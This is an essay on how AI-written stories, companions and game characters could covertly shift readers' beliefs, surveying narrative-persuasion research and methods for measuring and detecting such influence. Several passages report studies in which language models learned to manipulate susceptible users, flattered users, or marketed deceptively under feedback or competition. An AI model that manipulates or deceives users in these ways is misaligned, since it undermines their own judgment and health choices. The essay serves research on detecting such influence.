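# How AI-generated fiction, role-play and games can influence beliefs, and how that influence could be detected

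## What counts as covert influence through fiction

Covert influence through fiction is the use of a story or character to steer someone's beliefs or choices towards an aim that the person does not know about. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write stories, role-play, act as companions and write dialogue for video game characters. Like older fiction, this fiction can contain claims about the real world. Research on covert influence through fiction draws on the psychology of stories, the philosophy of manipulation and experiments with persuasive chatbots. Few studies test AI fiction directly, and the definitions below come from work on AI systems in general, mostly in ordinary chat.

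In a hypothetical online fantasy game, a player often visits an inn where a language model generates the innkeeper's dialogue as she talks to him. He gossips about the roads, the war in the north and the healers' guild. He tells her the guild knows that half its remedies do nothing and hides the deaths caused by the other half. He says sensible families treat fevers at home, and he returns to the theme most nights with a new anecdote. When she mentions that her mother is in hospital, he brings it up the next evening and asks whether the healers there have told her everything. The guild is fictional, but his stories could affect whether she trusts her own doctor or seeks treatment when she has a fever.

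That conversation could have come about in very different ways. A health charity may have published the game to argue against needless treatment and said so on the title screen. The innkeeper then gives reasons, and the player knows that somebody wants to convince her, so this is an open argument presented as fiction. Or a human writer might have built the inn around a tale of a greedy healer who lets a child die. That is a story with a moral, which the player can anticipate as readers of fables do.

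A third studio might have no view on medicine. Its model may have learned how innkeepers talk from novels full of quacks, or the studio may have tuned the character for longer sessions, and tales of wicked healers happened to keep people playing. The slant is real, but nobody intended it. Finally, a seller of home remedies may have paid the studio to add an instruction, invisible to players, to wear down trust in doctors. Only this last innkeeper serves a hidden aim in the full sense. Yet the player could read nearly the same lines in every version, so a transcript of her sessions often won't show which version she played.

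### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The most widely used vocabulary comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a group based largely at Google DeepMind. Influence is a broad term that covers persuasion as well as coercion and exploitation. Persuasion is influence on a belief or an action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation can mix in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames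 the client's body.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, gives concealment a larger role. It treats manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions, and it separates a system's stated intent (to help, to inform) from a hidden one (to upsell, to keep the user coming back). *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) centres its definition of AI manipulation on the hidden objective.

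Influence is covert when the player doesn't know its aim, and manipulative when its method bypasses her reasoning. If the remedy seller secretly paid the innkeeper, but the innkeeper gave only accurate, relevant reasons for treating mild fevers at home, the influence would be covert but not manipulative in the DeepMind sense. A charity appeal that openly plays on guilt is manipulative but not covert. The two usually occur together, which is presumably why many definitions combine them, but El-Sayed and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert.

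Deception doesn't require false statements either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who tries to keep another person from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The innkeeper could do the same by retelling real medical scandals in a medieval setting.

The unintended slant is harder to classify, because many accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to intend it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, a 2025 paper, calls this the trickery view and finds that it fits a fraudster who uses AI as a tool much better than a system whose manipulative behaviour emerges without anyone planning it. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For their purposes, it has intent if it can be understood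 as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. The innkeeper tuned for long sessions has an incentive to tell whatever story keeps the player in the session, though it may do no planning.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive language models, defines deception as strategic when a system can produce true output but selectively produces misleading output in response to particular rewards or instructions. This definition doesn't require settling whether the system has a mind, and one can test for such deception by changing the instructions. If the story portrays the guild as respectable when the studio deletes a line from the prompt, the slant came from that line.

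Under the strict definition, a slant with no aim behind it is not covert influence, though it may change the player's beliefs just as much. The session-length case is borderline. The studio has an undisclosed aim, to keep her playing, but her distrust of doctors is a by-product.

### Lines that nobody asserts

All of these definitions assume that someone is telling someone else something. That assumption holds less well in fiction because of the fictional frame, which is the shared understanding that what is said belongs to a story, role or game and is not a claim of truth. When the innkeeper accuses the guild, neither the studio nor the model claims that the accusation is true.

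Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models asks Claude almost never to lie, but its honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions. They do not cover performative assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Claude can therefore make false statements while playing a role that a user has requested. The constitution still forbids hidden agendas and false impressions created through framing, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. It describes deception as creating false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening.

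How far the role-play exemption extends to those other rules is open to interpretation. The most natural reading is that it covers the innkeeper's line but not the campaign behind it, because the player agreed to hear lies about a guild, not to have her view of her mother's doctors changed. Anthropic's comparison with tarot supports this reading. A model may explain what a card means without vouching for tarot, partly because the user can always ask what the model thinks of tarot itself. The player loses that option if the innkeeper never steps out of character. A rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, applies more directly to the campaign, since it tells models to avoid "steering users with an agenda".

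Some researchers define deception by its effect, which avoids the problem of assertion. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts an earlier definition to algorithms, under which a system deceives if it causes someone to accept a falsehood as true while not itself operating as though it were true. Accepting a claim means acting as if it were true. By that test, the innkeeper deceives the player once she starts to put off seeing a doctor, regardless of the fictional frame. The drawback is that the definition is broad. Carroll and colleagues note a similar worry about an effect-based definition of manipulation, which might label a harmless story that plays on the emotions as harmful.

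Fiction also makes it unreliable to spot manipulation by looking for its typical tactics, which is a common shortcut. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count eight such tactics in a chatbot's replies, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and the maligning of outsiders. A competent villain in a fantasy game will use most of them in an evening, and the player will expect him to.

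Sometimes only one side treats a conversation as fiction. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, reproduces an exchange in which a user says they want to travel the world and tell people about the chatbot's "inception". In its reasoning, the model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, classes the conversation as creative role-play and concludes that the persona should continue without claiming sentience in a scientific sense. Its reply then calls the journey the mission the persona was born for, and doesn't mention the distinction between role-play and a scientific claim of sentience. The user's message reads as literal, though one excerpt cannot establish what the user believed.

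A conversation can also have a fictional frame that nobody declared. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines the conversations of a ChatGPT user named Brooks with a chatbot persona called Lawrence. It interprets them as following familiar science fiction plots, with Brooks as a lone hero and Lawrence as his superhumanly skilled helper, and argues that these roles shaped how Brooks took the chatbot's claims and left him no critical distance. The interpretation is persuasive, though it is based on one man's transcripts. It suggests that fiction can organise a conversation that at least one participant takes to be factual.

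### Stories, companions and game characters

People encounter AI fiction in three main settings. In the first, a model generates a story that someone reads or helps to write. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system of the same name that asks people about their circumstances, drafts the opening of a story about their own life under some future policy, and works out a plot. It then suggests the next words as they type, and they can accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The system's developers say a fixed story can show what happens to someone, but not what would happen in your job or on your commute.

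Role-play and companion chat have no finished text. The user talks with a persona, the character a model is set up to play, sometimes for months. Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with personas, expect the character to stay consistent, according to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026). Some paste in summaries to remind the character of earlier events, and they take over the writing when the story stalls. Any influence the story has therefore comes partly from what the user wrote, which makes it harder to tell who steered whom.

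An innkeeper in a game is usually a non-player character (NPC), a character that software runs. In older games, NPCs recite lines from a script, but a language model lets them answer anything the player says. A player who talks to the innkeeper to get a quest or a bed for the night may give little thought to the innkeeper's opinions.

Novels and films have always been able to carry a slant, so the case for treating AI fiction separately depends on what is new about it. AI systems can produce fiction on demand, at the length and on the subject the reader wants. They can also respond to the reader. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a system can adjust a manipulative strategy after each reply, and that long exchanges allow it to persuade in steps too small to notice. If the system has memory, a character such as an innkeeper can later bring up personal details the user shared, such as having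 a mother in hospital. These features increase what a system could do, but they are not evidence that AI fiction changes people's beliefs more than novels and films do.

One author can now produce millions of private versions of a story, and this is the change that matters most for detection. Critics, parents and rivals can all read the same novel and argue about its politics, but usually only the player sees her conversations with an AI-generated innkeeper in a game, since the studio will review almost none of them. If every version pushed players slightly in the same direction, the effect could add up across a population, even though the push would look like a quirk in any single version.

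### How researchers measure influence

Most experiments measure belief shift by asking people to rate a statement, often from 0 to 100, before and after the exposure. For the innkeeper, the statement might be "Doctors hide the harm their treatments do". A shift alone proves little, because ratings can also change over time, or because people get bored or guess what the researcher hopes to see. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to different versions, such as the slanted innkeeper and one who talks only about dragons, and compare the groups. With enough players, random assignment spreads anxious, sceptical and recently ill people about evenly, so a difference between the groups should come from the slant.

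A study's control group determines what its comparison measures. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group one-sided information on flip-through cards, so their results show how much a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, not its effect compared with no information. Ashkinaze and colleagues used two control groups, one of which read an expert's story on the same subject while the other used the same writing tool on an unrelated theme. This design separates the effect of the subject from the effect of co-writing.

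Researchers can compare studies that use different scales by dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive shifted by 5.83 points on average, and the comparison group by 1.44. The standard deviation was about 22 points, so the gap of 4.39 points is 0.20 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. If the shifts followed a bell curve, the average person in the first group would have shifted more than about 58% of the second group. The average can also hide who moved, since the median shift in the first group was only 2 points.

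Estimates usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimate one effect on policy attitudes at 0.10 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.24. Because the interval includes zero, this comparison doesn't establish whether there was any effect.

The same two percentages can sound modest or dramatic depending on how they are compared. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative moves in 30.3% of a model's replies when they instructed it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The difference is 21.5 percentage points, and the first rate is about 3.4 times the second. The odds ratio is about 4.5, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and a ratio of 1.0 means no difference. The underlying percentages matter because, for rare events,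 an odds ratio of 2 may mean a rise from 1% to 2%.

Those figures describe the model's behaviour, which the same researchers call propensity. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

Experiments provide the best evidence of cause, but most are short, and ethics boards rightly forbid real harm, which is why Akbulut and colleagues had people choose between invented food supplements. Surveys reach ordinary users over longer periods and can estimate how common a habit or belief is. It is harder to tell from a survey whether fiction caused a belief, since people who already distrust doctors may be more likely to enjoy a fictional innkeeper who disparages them. Conversation logs record what the system and the user wrote, at a scale no laboratory matches, but researchers have to infer what the user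 believes. A case report can follow one person closely enough to reveal a route of influence that no experimenter had thought to test, but it can't show how common that route is or how the person would have fared without the chatbot.

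## How a story, a role or a companion could change a belief

Suppose the player in the fantasy game comes to trust her doctor less. Psychologists and game scholars have proposed several ways that stories like the innkeeper's could cause this. She may have been too absorbed to object, or she may have forgotten that a claim came from a game. She may have argued the innkeeper's side herself, or picked up an outlook from her own character or the game's rules. Or she may have come to trust the innkeeper. Most of this theory predates language models and is based on novels, television dramas, speeches and ordinary video games. The explanations differ on whose beliefs should change and when, so experiments can in principle distinguish between them.

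### Absorption and fewer objections

The best-known account of how stories can change beliefs starts from transportation, or absorption in a story. In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveler who leaves her own world, loses touch with parts of it and comes back somewhat changed. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) developed this metaphor into a theory of persuasion and introduced a questionnaire to measure transportation.

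As a reader becomes absorbed in a story, her attention, mental images and feelings all focus on its events. She finds it harder to recall outside facts that contradict the story, and stopping to check a claim would spoil the fun. She therefore does less counterarguing, meaning that she thinks of fewer objections to the story's claims. Green and Brock borrowed a premise from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving takes extra effort. They also suggested that a vivid story can work like first-hand experience, and that readers who like a character can give more weight to that character's beliefs.

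In one of their experiments, 69 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient murdering a girl in a shopping mall. The students then went back and circled "false notes", anything that did not ring true. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 on average and the less absorbed about 11. That fits the theory, but the students did the circling after they had finished reading, and finding a story implausible may be what keeps a reader from getting lost in it.

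A later experiment in the same paper dealt with part of this problem by changing how absorbed people were. Some students read a short story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on the ice, as they normally would, while others also looked for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. Looking for words lowered absorption from 63.8 to 59.0 on a scale from 15 to 105. It also lowered agreement with beliefs the story implied, such as that a person should die for their best friend, from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. People who had not read the story averaged 4.50, so the story raised normal readers' agreement by about a third of a point, and the distraction removed more than half of that increase. The distracted readers also remembered slightly less of the plot, and one of the two corrections for this weakened the result.

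Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, applied similar reasoning to dramas that carry a health or social message. They argued that viewers cannot be absorbed in a story and counterargue at the same time. Devasia, Zhao and Lee (2025), in *Does the Story Matter?*, point out that this implies a viewer who manages to argue back was not absorbed enough. Taken strictly, that makes the theory impossible to refute, because any objection a viewer raises counts as proof that she was not absorbed. To test the theory, researchers have to measure absorption and counterarguing separately and check whether one falls as the other rises.

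*Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* tests whether absorption in a story changes beliefs by reducing counterarguing. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi had 367 undergraduates watch either a television drama or a non-narrative programme about the consequences of teenage pregnancy. Among those who saw the drama, more absorbed viewers reported more counterarguing, while viewers who identified with the characters, taking on their feelings and goals, reported less. Counterarguing had no detectable link with viewers' intentions to practise safe sex, so the results supported neither step from absorption to belief. Moyer-Gusé and Nabi suspect that their questionnaire was at fault, because absorbed viewers may have been arguing with a character's decisions rather than with the message. These findings are also correlations within one group, since the researchers did not randomly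 assign viewers to identify with characters.

There is also less support now for the idea that absorbed readers lose touch with the real world. *Narrative Transportation*, a review by Green and Appel (2024), cites a study that tracked people's attention during a story and found that those who were more absorbed thought more about themselves and real life. Perhaps stories change beliefs by reminding people of their own memories. That would help the innkeeper influence the player, since his question about her mother makes her think of a real hospital.

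Besides objections, Emily Moyer-Gusé's entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008) covers reactance, which is the urge to push back against anyone who seems to be limiting one's choices, and the feeling that bad things happen to other people. A story that looks like entertainment gives people little reason for reactance. In the experiment with the pregnancy drama, viewers who perceived an intent to persuade them reported more reactance, and those with more reactance had weaker intentions to practise safe sex. The link between perceived intent and reactance did not appear for the non-narrative programme, which was more openly persuasive. A remedy seller who secretly advertises through an innkeeper character may therefore lose more influence when players notice than one who advertised openly. But a meta-analysis that Green and Appel cite found that stories met less resistance than other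 messages even when their purpose was obvious, so players who know about the sponsor may still be easier to persuade than readers of a leaflet.

Their review also describes work suggesting that stories reduce people's scrutiny of arguments. Putting an argument in a story therefore helps if the argument is weak, but a strong argument would be more persuasive as a plain list of facts. If that also holds for games, a seller with poor evidence has a strong reason to make its case through an innkeeper character, while a charity with good evidence against needless treatment has little reason to do so.

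### Forgetting where a claim came from

Absorption seems to matter most for beliefs that a plot implies. Green and Appel report a study in which absorption was unrelated to how many false facts people picked up from characters' passing remarks. People in that research picked up more errors from lists than from stories. Something else must explain how readers pick up false facts, and one candidate is poor memory for the source.

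Suppose the innkeeper says that willow bark cures a fever faster than anything a healer sells. The player gives the remark little weight because it came from a character in a game. Psychologists call this kind of reason for doubt a discounting cue. A month later she remembers the claim but not who made it, so she no longer has that reason to doubt it and believes it more than she did at first. A persuasive effect that grows after the exposure ends is called a sleeper effect, an idea that goes back to work by Carl Hovland and colleagues in the 1940s.

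Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, set out two conditions for a story's persuasive effect to grow over time. Readers must quickly forget the source or stop connecting it with the content, and they must continue to remember the content. There is some evidence for both. Soon after reading, people can usually say that a fact came from a story, but they get worse at this after a delay such as a week. Stories are also easier to remember than expository text.

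The prediction is useful because general theories of persuasion predict the opposite. According to the most influential, the elaboration likelihood model, a change of mind lasts only if the person thought carefully about the message. Few people think carefully about medical claims made by a fictional innkeeper, so any change in belief should fade. Appel and Richter found that belief grew over two weeks, but this does not by itself show that forgetting the source caused the growth. If belief grew just as much in readers who still remembered the source, the forgetting explanation would be wrong. It would also be doubtful if readers had fully believed the claim from the start, because they would have had no initial doubt about the source to lose.

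When someone plays a game every night, the game's innkeeper keeps reminding her where his claims come from. On this account, her beliefs should shift after she stops playing, so a survey at the end of a session would miss the change.

Gerrig and his colleague Deborah Prentice found that readers adopt general claims, such as the false claim that mental illness is contagious, more readily than details tied to the story's setting. In a game, "The guild hid nine deaths last winter" is a detail about the game's world, while "Most fevers pass without a healer" is a general claim that a player could also apply in real life.

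### Talking oneself into it

In role-play and interactive fiction, the player speaks as well as listens. In *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954), Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a talk in favour of an assigned position while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position than the listeners did. In a follow-up, Janis and King found that improvising a talk changed opinions more than reading one aloud.

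Their explanation was that someone who has to defend a position looks for arguments in its favour and, for the time being, ignores the other side. She picks the arguments she finds convincing herself, and she knows better than anyone else what would persuade her.

Two later theories explain belief change without a search for arguments. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when they act against their own views, and that they can relieve the discomfort by changing the view. They are more likely to change it when they have no good excuse for what they did. In a 1959 experiment, students told the next participant that a dull task had been fun. Those paid one dollar to say so later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty. Daryl Bem responded with self-perception theory, which explains the change without discomfort. It holds that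 people partly work out what they think by observing what they do, as they would with a stranger, especially when they had no firm opinion to begin with.

Fiction should weaken both of these effects. The player can explain her words by saying she was playing a character, so she should feel little dissonance. An observer who knew she was voicing a bitter ex-apprentice wouldn't infer that she hates doctors, and by Bem's reasoning she shouldn't infer it either. Only Janis and King's explanation applies just as well in fiction, because she still remembers the arguments she invented for the apprentice after she logs off. It is therefore the explanation to take most seriously for AI role-play, at least until experiments distinguish between the three.

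Experiments could separate these explanations. If people who recite a finished script shift their beliefs as much as people who compose their own lines, the search for arguments does not explain the shift. If people who chose the role shift much more than people who had to play it, dissonance becomes a more likely explanation. If listeners shift as much as speakers, there is no self-persuasion to explain.

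Language models can suggest the player's own lines. Someone who accepts an argument suggested by Ashkinaze and colleagues' co-writing system has in a sense authored it, but the system found it, so it isn't clear whether she counts as a speaker or a listener in the terms of the 1954 study. Other projects rely on the related idea of perspective-taking, or imagining the world from someone else's position. In *A Day in Their Shoes* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, people play a janitor, firefighter, police officer or caregiver in interactive fiction that a language model writes as they go.

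### Avatars and rules

A game can also influence players through their avatars. A player who controls a tall, handsome or frightening avatar starts to behave as she expects such a person to behave. Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson named this the Proteus effect in 2007. Some of the change may last after she leaves the virtual world. Green and Appel mention greater confidence in negotiation among people with taller avatars, and a meta-analysis in which the overall effect was small to medium. They also note that the effect can occur without a storyline.

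Yee and Bailenson explained the effect with Bem's self-perception theory, arguing that a player who sees herself as tall concludes that she is confident. A simpler possibility is that the avatar brings certain ideas to mind. If so, watching someone else's avatar should affect her as much as controlling one, and self-perception would not be needed to explain the effect.

Devasia and colleagues describe a related pattern, the mimesis effect, in which players prefer actions that suit the role the game has given them. People cast as heroes tend to behave well in the game, and people cast as villains tend to behave badly. If the game casts the player as an apprentice who fled the healers' guild, she will say harsh things about healers because the role calls for it. Her lines in the game are poor evidence of her beliefs, so researchers have to ask her later, out of character, what she thinks of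 doctors.

Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, described a less obvious route in *Persuasive Games* (2007). He called it procedural rhetoric, meaning persuasion through rules and processes instead of words or pictures. One of his examples is a satirical game about running a fast-food company. Players trying to win find that they can hardly keep the business going without making corrupt and destructive choices.

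The fantasy game could do the same for medicine even if the innkeeper said nothing. Suppose a visit to the guild costs half the player's gold and cures her character no faster than rest, while willow bark works nearly every time. She tries both, notices which works better and forms a model of how healing works. She might then apply that model to her own life, but this last step is less certain. Many players have learned that fire beats ice in a game without concluding anything about real fire. If players can state the rule correctly, but their views of real medicine still match those of people who never played, then they have learned only about the game. And if reading a one-page description of the rules changes views just as much as playing, then playing has no additional effect.

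In an ordinary game, an inspector can find the number in the code that sets how well willow bark works. When a language model acts as referee, the text it generates may determine each time whether the patient recovers. A bias in those outcomes might not appear in any line of code, so finding it would take many playthroughs.

### Trust in a character

The remaining account concerns the speaker. In *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956), Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described how radio and television hosts chat to the audience as if to friends. Listeners and viewers respond in kind, and over time they feel they know the host. A parasocial relationship is such a bond, felt with a media figure or character that cannot return it as a person would. Researchers distinguish it from parasocial interaction, which is the passing sense of being in a conversation while watching.

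With regular contact, the player begins to think of the innkeeper as one of the people in her life. Advice from a friend feels less like pressure than advice from a stranger, and she is less inclined to check it. Studies of scripted media support parts of this. In the study by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, viewers who felt more parasocial interaction with the drama's characters reported less reactance. In an experiment that Green and Appel describe, readers formed stronger intentions to drive fuel-efficiently when the story's character was more trustworthy.

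Horton and Wohl thought of the bond as one-sided, controlled by the performer and unable to develop mutually. A companion chatbot fits that description less well because it answers, it may remember last week's conversation, and the user can change the subject. "Parasocial" still applies if answering someone is different from caring about them, but the theory now has to cover a character who, unlike a television host, can ask follow-up questions and find out that a user's mother is in hospital.

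People can like a character without believing everything it says, just as many people are fond of a relative whose medical advice they ignore. To test the idea that a deeper bond makes people trust a character's claims more, researchers could randomly assign some people to chat with the character for weeks. The idea would be wrong if those people grew more attached to the character but trusted its claims no more than newcomers did.

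### Steering that nobody planned

All of these routes can change a belief without anyone intending it. A system can develop a slant when developers train it on its users' approval or on how long they stay.

The model produces replies, and users rate them or keep playing. Training then makes replies like the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. Because ratings don't record why a reply succeeded, training reinforces a reply that played on a user's fears as much as one that helped her, if both earned a thumbs-up. And if players' messages show which of them are anxious, the model can learn to tell its stories about wicked healers mainly to them.

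In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversation and booking help. The model learned to get good ratings by manipulating users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, it learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Screening the training data with another model sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because other language models played all the users, the study shows that training can produce such a strategy but doesn't measure how often real people would reward it.

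Evidence from a real product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had been keeping this behaviour in check. The flattery was unplanned and reached a mass audience, though flattering people is different from steering them towards a particular belief. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for sales, votes and attention from simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and this kind of misbehaviour emerged even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

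None of this work involved fiction, where the problem is probably harder to detect. A model that screens for lies would have nothing to flag in a story about an invented guild. Deleting a line from the prompt and checking whether the slant disappears would also miss the innkeeper's slant, because there is no hidden instruction to delete.

### Do readers keep fiction and belief apart?

There is a good case that this worry is misplaced. Novel readers hold hundreds of false statements in mind without believing them, and people do this easily from childhood. An early experiment that Green and Brock cite suggested that readers store facts from a story separately from what they know about the world. Viewers of a political drama may form opinions about politics from it, but they don't think its president holds office.

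On this view, much of what looks like leakage is sensible learning. Readers know roughly what authors check. Someone who reads a naval adventure can reasonably learn how a sextant works without believing that the captain existed. She judges how likely each part of the book is to be true, as she would with a newspaper.

The philosopher David Lewis showed why the sorting is difficult. Stories leave almost everything out, and readers fill it in. In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), Lewis proposed that something is true in a story if, roughly, it would be true in a world where someone told the story as known fact and everything else was as much like our world as possible. Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, even if no story mentions it, because Baker Street does in fact lie nearer to Paddington. In a second version of the theory, Lewis filled the gaps with what people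 in the author's community generally believed rather than the actual facts. The two versions can give different answers about a Holmes story in which a snake climbs a bell rope. If real snakes of that species can't climb ropes, Holmes may have got the case wrong under the first version, but he can still be right under the second, provided the author's contemporaries didn't know this about the snake.

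Lewis's theory is about what is true *in* a story, not what anyone should believe afterwards, but it shows how much of a fictional world is borrowed from the real one. When the innkeeper mentions that fevers usually break on the third day, the player can't tell whether the line comes from real medicine or was made up. She can easily leave invented people and places behind in the game, but this is much harder with background that could belong to either world, and a writer who wanted to mislead her would put the falsehood there. A reader can get some sense of how careful a human novelist is, but she has less to go on with a model that draws on a medical textbook in one sentence and invents the next.

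Readers sometimes reject what a story tells them. People who will accept dragons resist when a narrator says that a mother was right to kill her baby because it was a girl, an example adapted from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), Tamar Gendler argued that readers could imagine this but don't want to, because they suspect the author of inviting them to apply the moral view to real life. If she is right, readers monitor which views they take from fiction, which gives the separation view real psychological support. Other philosophers, including Brian Weatherson, think readers resist because the story cannot make such a claim true. The author decides what happens, but whether it was right depends on those events, so the author can't decide that separately. On this explanation, resistance doesn't protect readers from adopting a story's views.

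Even on Gendler's account, the defence works only against verdicts that clash with the reader's values. The player would probably notice if the innkeeper said it was right to let healers starve. But if he says that the healers hid nine deaths last winter, she can easily imagine it, and she then reaches that verdict on her own.

The separation view also implies that telling people a story is invented should reduce its effect. Across four experiments, Green and Brock mostly found that telling them made no difference. In the last experiment, nearly everyone knew whether they had read fact or fiction, and beliefs were the same in both groups. I would not conclude much from this alone, because several of those beliefs concerned loyalty and sacrifice, and an invented story can illustrate a value as well as a true one.

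Among readers in the murder story experiment who correctly remembered which label they had seen, those who thought the story was true agreed with it more on two of four measures, including views about psychiatric patients. So complete separation looks wrong as a general rule. A weaker version is plausible, in which people discount what fiction implies about the facts while they remember it was fiction, and are less guarded about values.

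The table sets the accounts side by side. Several entries are inferences, because the original theories left those questions open.

| Account | Whose beliefs should shift most | Over the following weeks | Effect of a clear "this is fiction" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | The most absorbed, if they also object less | Lasts or grows, though general persuasion theories predict fading | Little |
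| Forgotten source | People who recall the claim but not the story | Grows as the source fades | Smaller shift at first, less difference later |
| Self-persuasion | People who composed arguments in their own words | Lasts while they remember the arguments | Little if the arguments do the work, a large reduction if dissonance does |
| Avatar traits | People who controlled the avatar, with or without a plot | Fades after the role ends | Little |
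| Game rules | People who learned the rules by playing and think they match reality | Lasts while the rules still seem realistic | Reduces the shift if players conclude that the rules are arbitrary |
| Bond with a character | Long-term users who feel close to the character | Builds with contact | Little once the bond has formed |
| Fiction kept apart | Nobody, except on points the author probably checked | No growth | A large reduction |

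## Experiments with stories that people read

Researchers can test several of these accounts by planting a claim in a story, such as the innkeeper's remark that willow bark cures a fever, and later asking readers whether they believe it. Psychologists have run such experiments with human-written stories since the early 1990s, and their results give a baseline for judging stories written by language models.

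### False facts in human-written stories

Appel and Richter ran their experiment with 81 people at the University of Cologne. Of these, 58 read a 19-page story called *The Kidnapping*, about a student whose parents and friends stage his abduction. Its characters discuss 16 matters of fact in passing, such as whether exercise is good for the heart, and they get half of them wrong. The story had two versions, and what the characters said about each matter was true in one and false in the other. The other 23 people read an extract from an unrelated novel.

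Half the participants rated the claims on a nine-point scale right after reading, and the other half did so about two weeks later. Appel and Richter subtracted the average rating of people who had read the unrelated novel, so a score of zero means that the story had no effect. The false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points in the group that rated them right after reading, and by 0.61 points in the group that waited two weeks. The characters' true claims made little difference at either time (0.00 and +0.15), presumably because most people already believed them.

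The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The statistical test compared the gap between true and false claims, which went from 0.34 to 0.76 points, and about a third of that increase came from the true claims. Appel and Richter did not test the growth for false claims separately. Based on their published standard errors, the rise for false claims from 0.34 to 0.61 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Different people also answered at the two times, so the experiment did not measure change in any one person's beliefs.

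The evidence for the immediate effect is stronger. The false claims influenced people who enjoy demanding mental work about as much as everyone else. Right after reading, people also felt less sure of their answers on topics the story had got wrong than on topics it had got right. Two weeks later, that difference had nearly gone. Appel and Richter take this as a sign that the false facts had merged with what people already knew, but the change over time was not statistically significant. They did not test whether people had forgotten where a claim came from, but they suggest that a later study remind some readers of the story just before they answer.

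Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had tested memory more directly in 2003. Their participants read short stories that contained correct and incorrect facts, and later gave some of the stories' errors as answers on a general-knowledge test. The test went further than a rating because people had to produce the false claim themselves. It also shows how the player might pass on the innkeeper's medical advice without ever deciding that she believed it.

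The average effect of a persuasive story is modest. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled earlier experiments and found a correlation of about 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs, and about 0.19 for attitudes. Each is equivalent to a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. Much of this research uses stories designed to persuade, often about health, so the average is a better guide to the charity's version of the innkeeper than to a version whose slant is accidental.

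Other research on the sleeper effect gives some reason to doubt that fiction should produce one. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion grew more over time when people had thought about the message and learned of the reason to doubt it only afterwards. Readers of novels usually know from the start that they are reading fiction, and they rarely scrutinise a character's passing remarks. However, in a 2011 study by Jakob Jensen and colleagues, viewers of a television legal drama were more likely to endorse a false claim from it two weeks later than straight afterwards. This gives the Cologne result some support from another medium, but the finding is still plausible rather than established, and it isn't enough to assume that a claim from a game becomes more convincing with time.

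### Stories by language models

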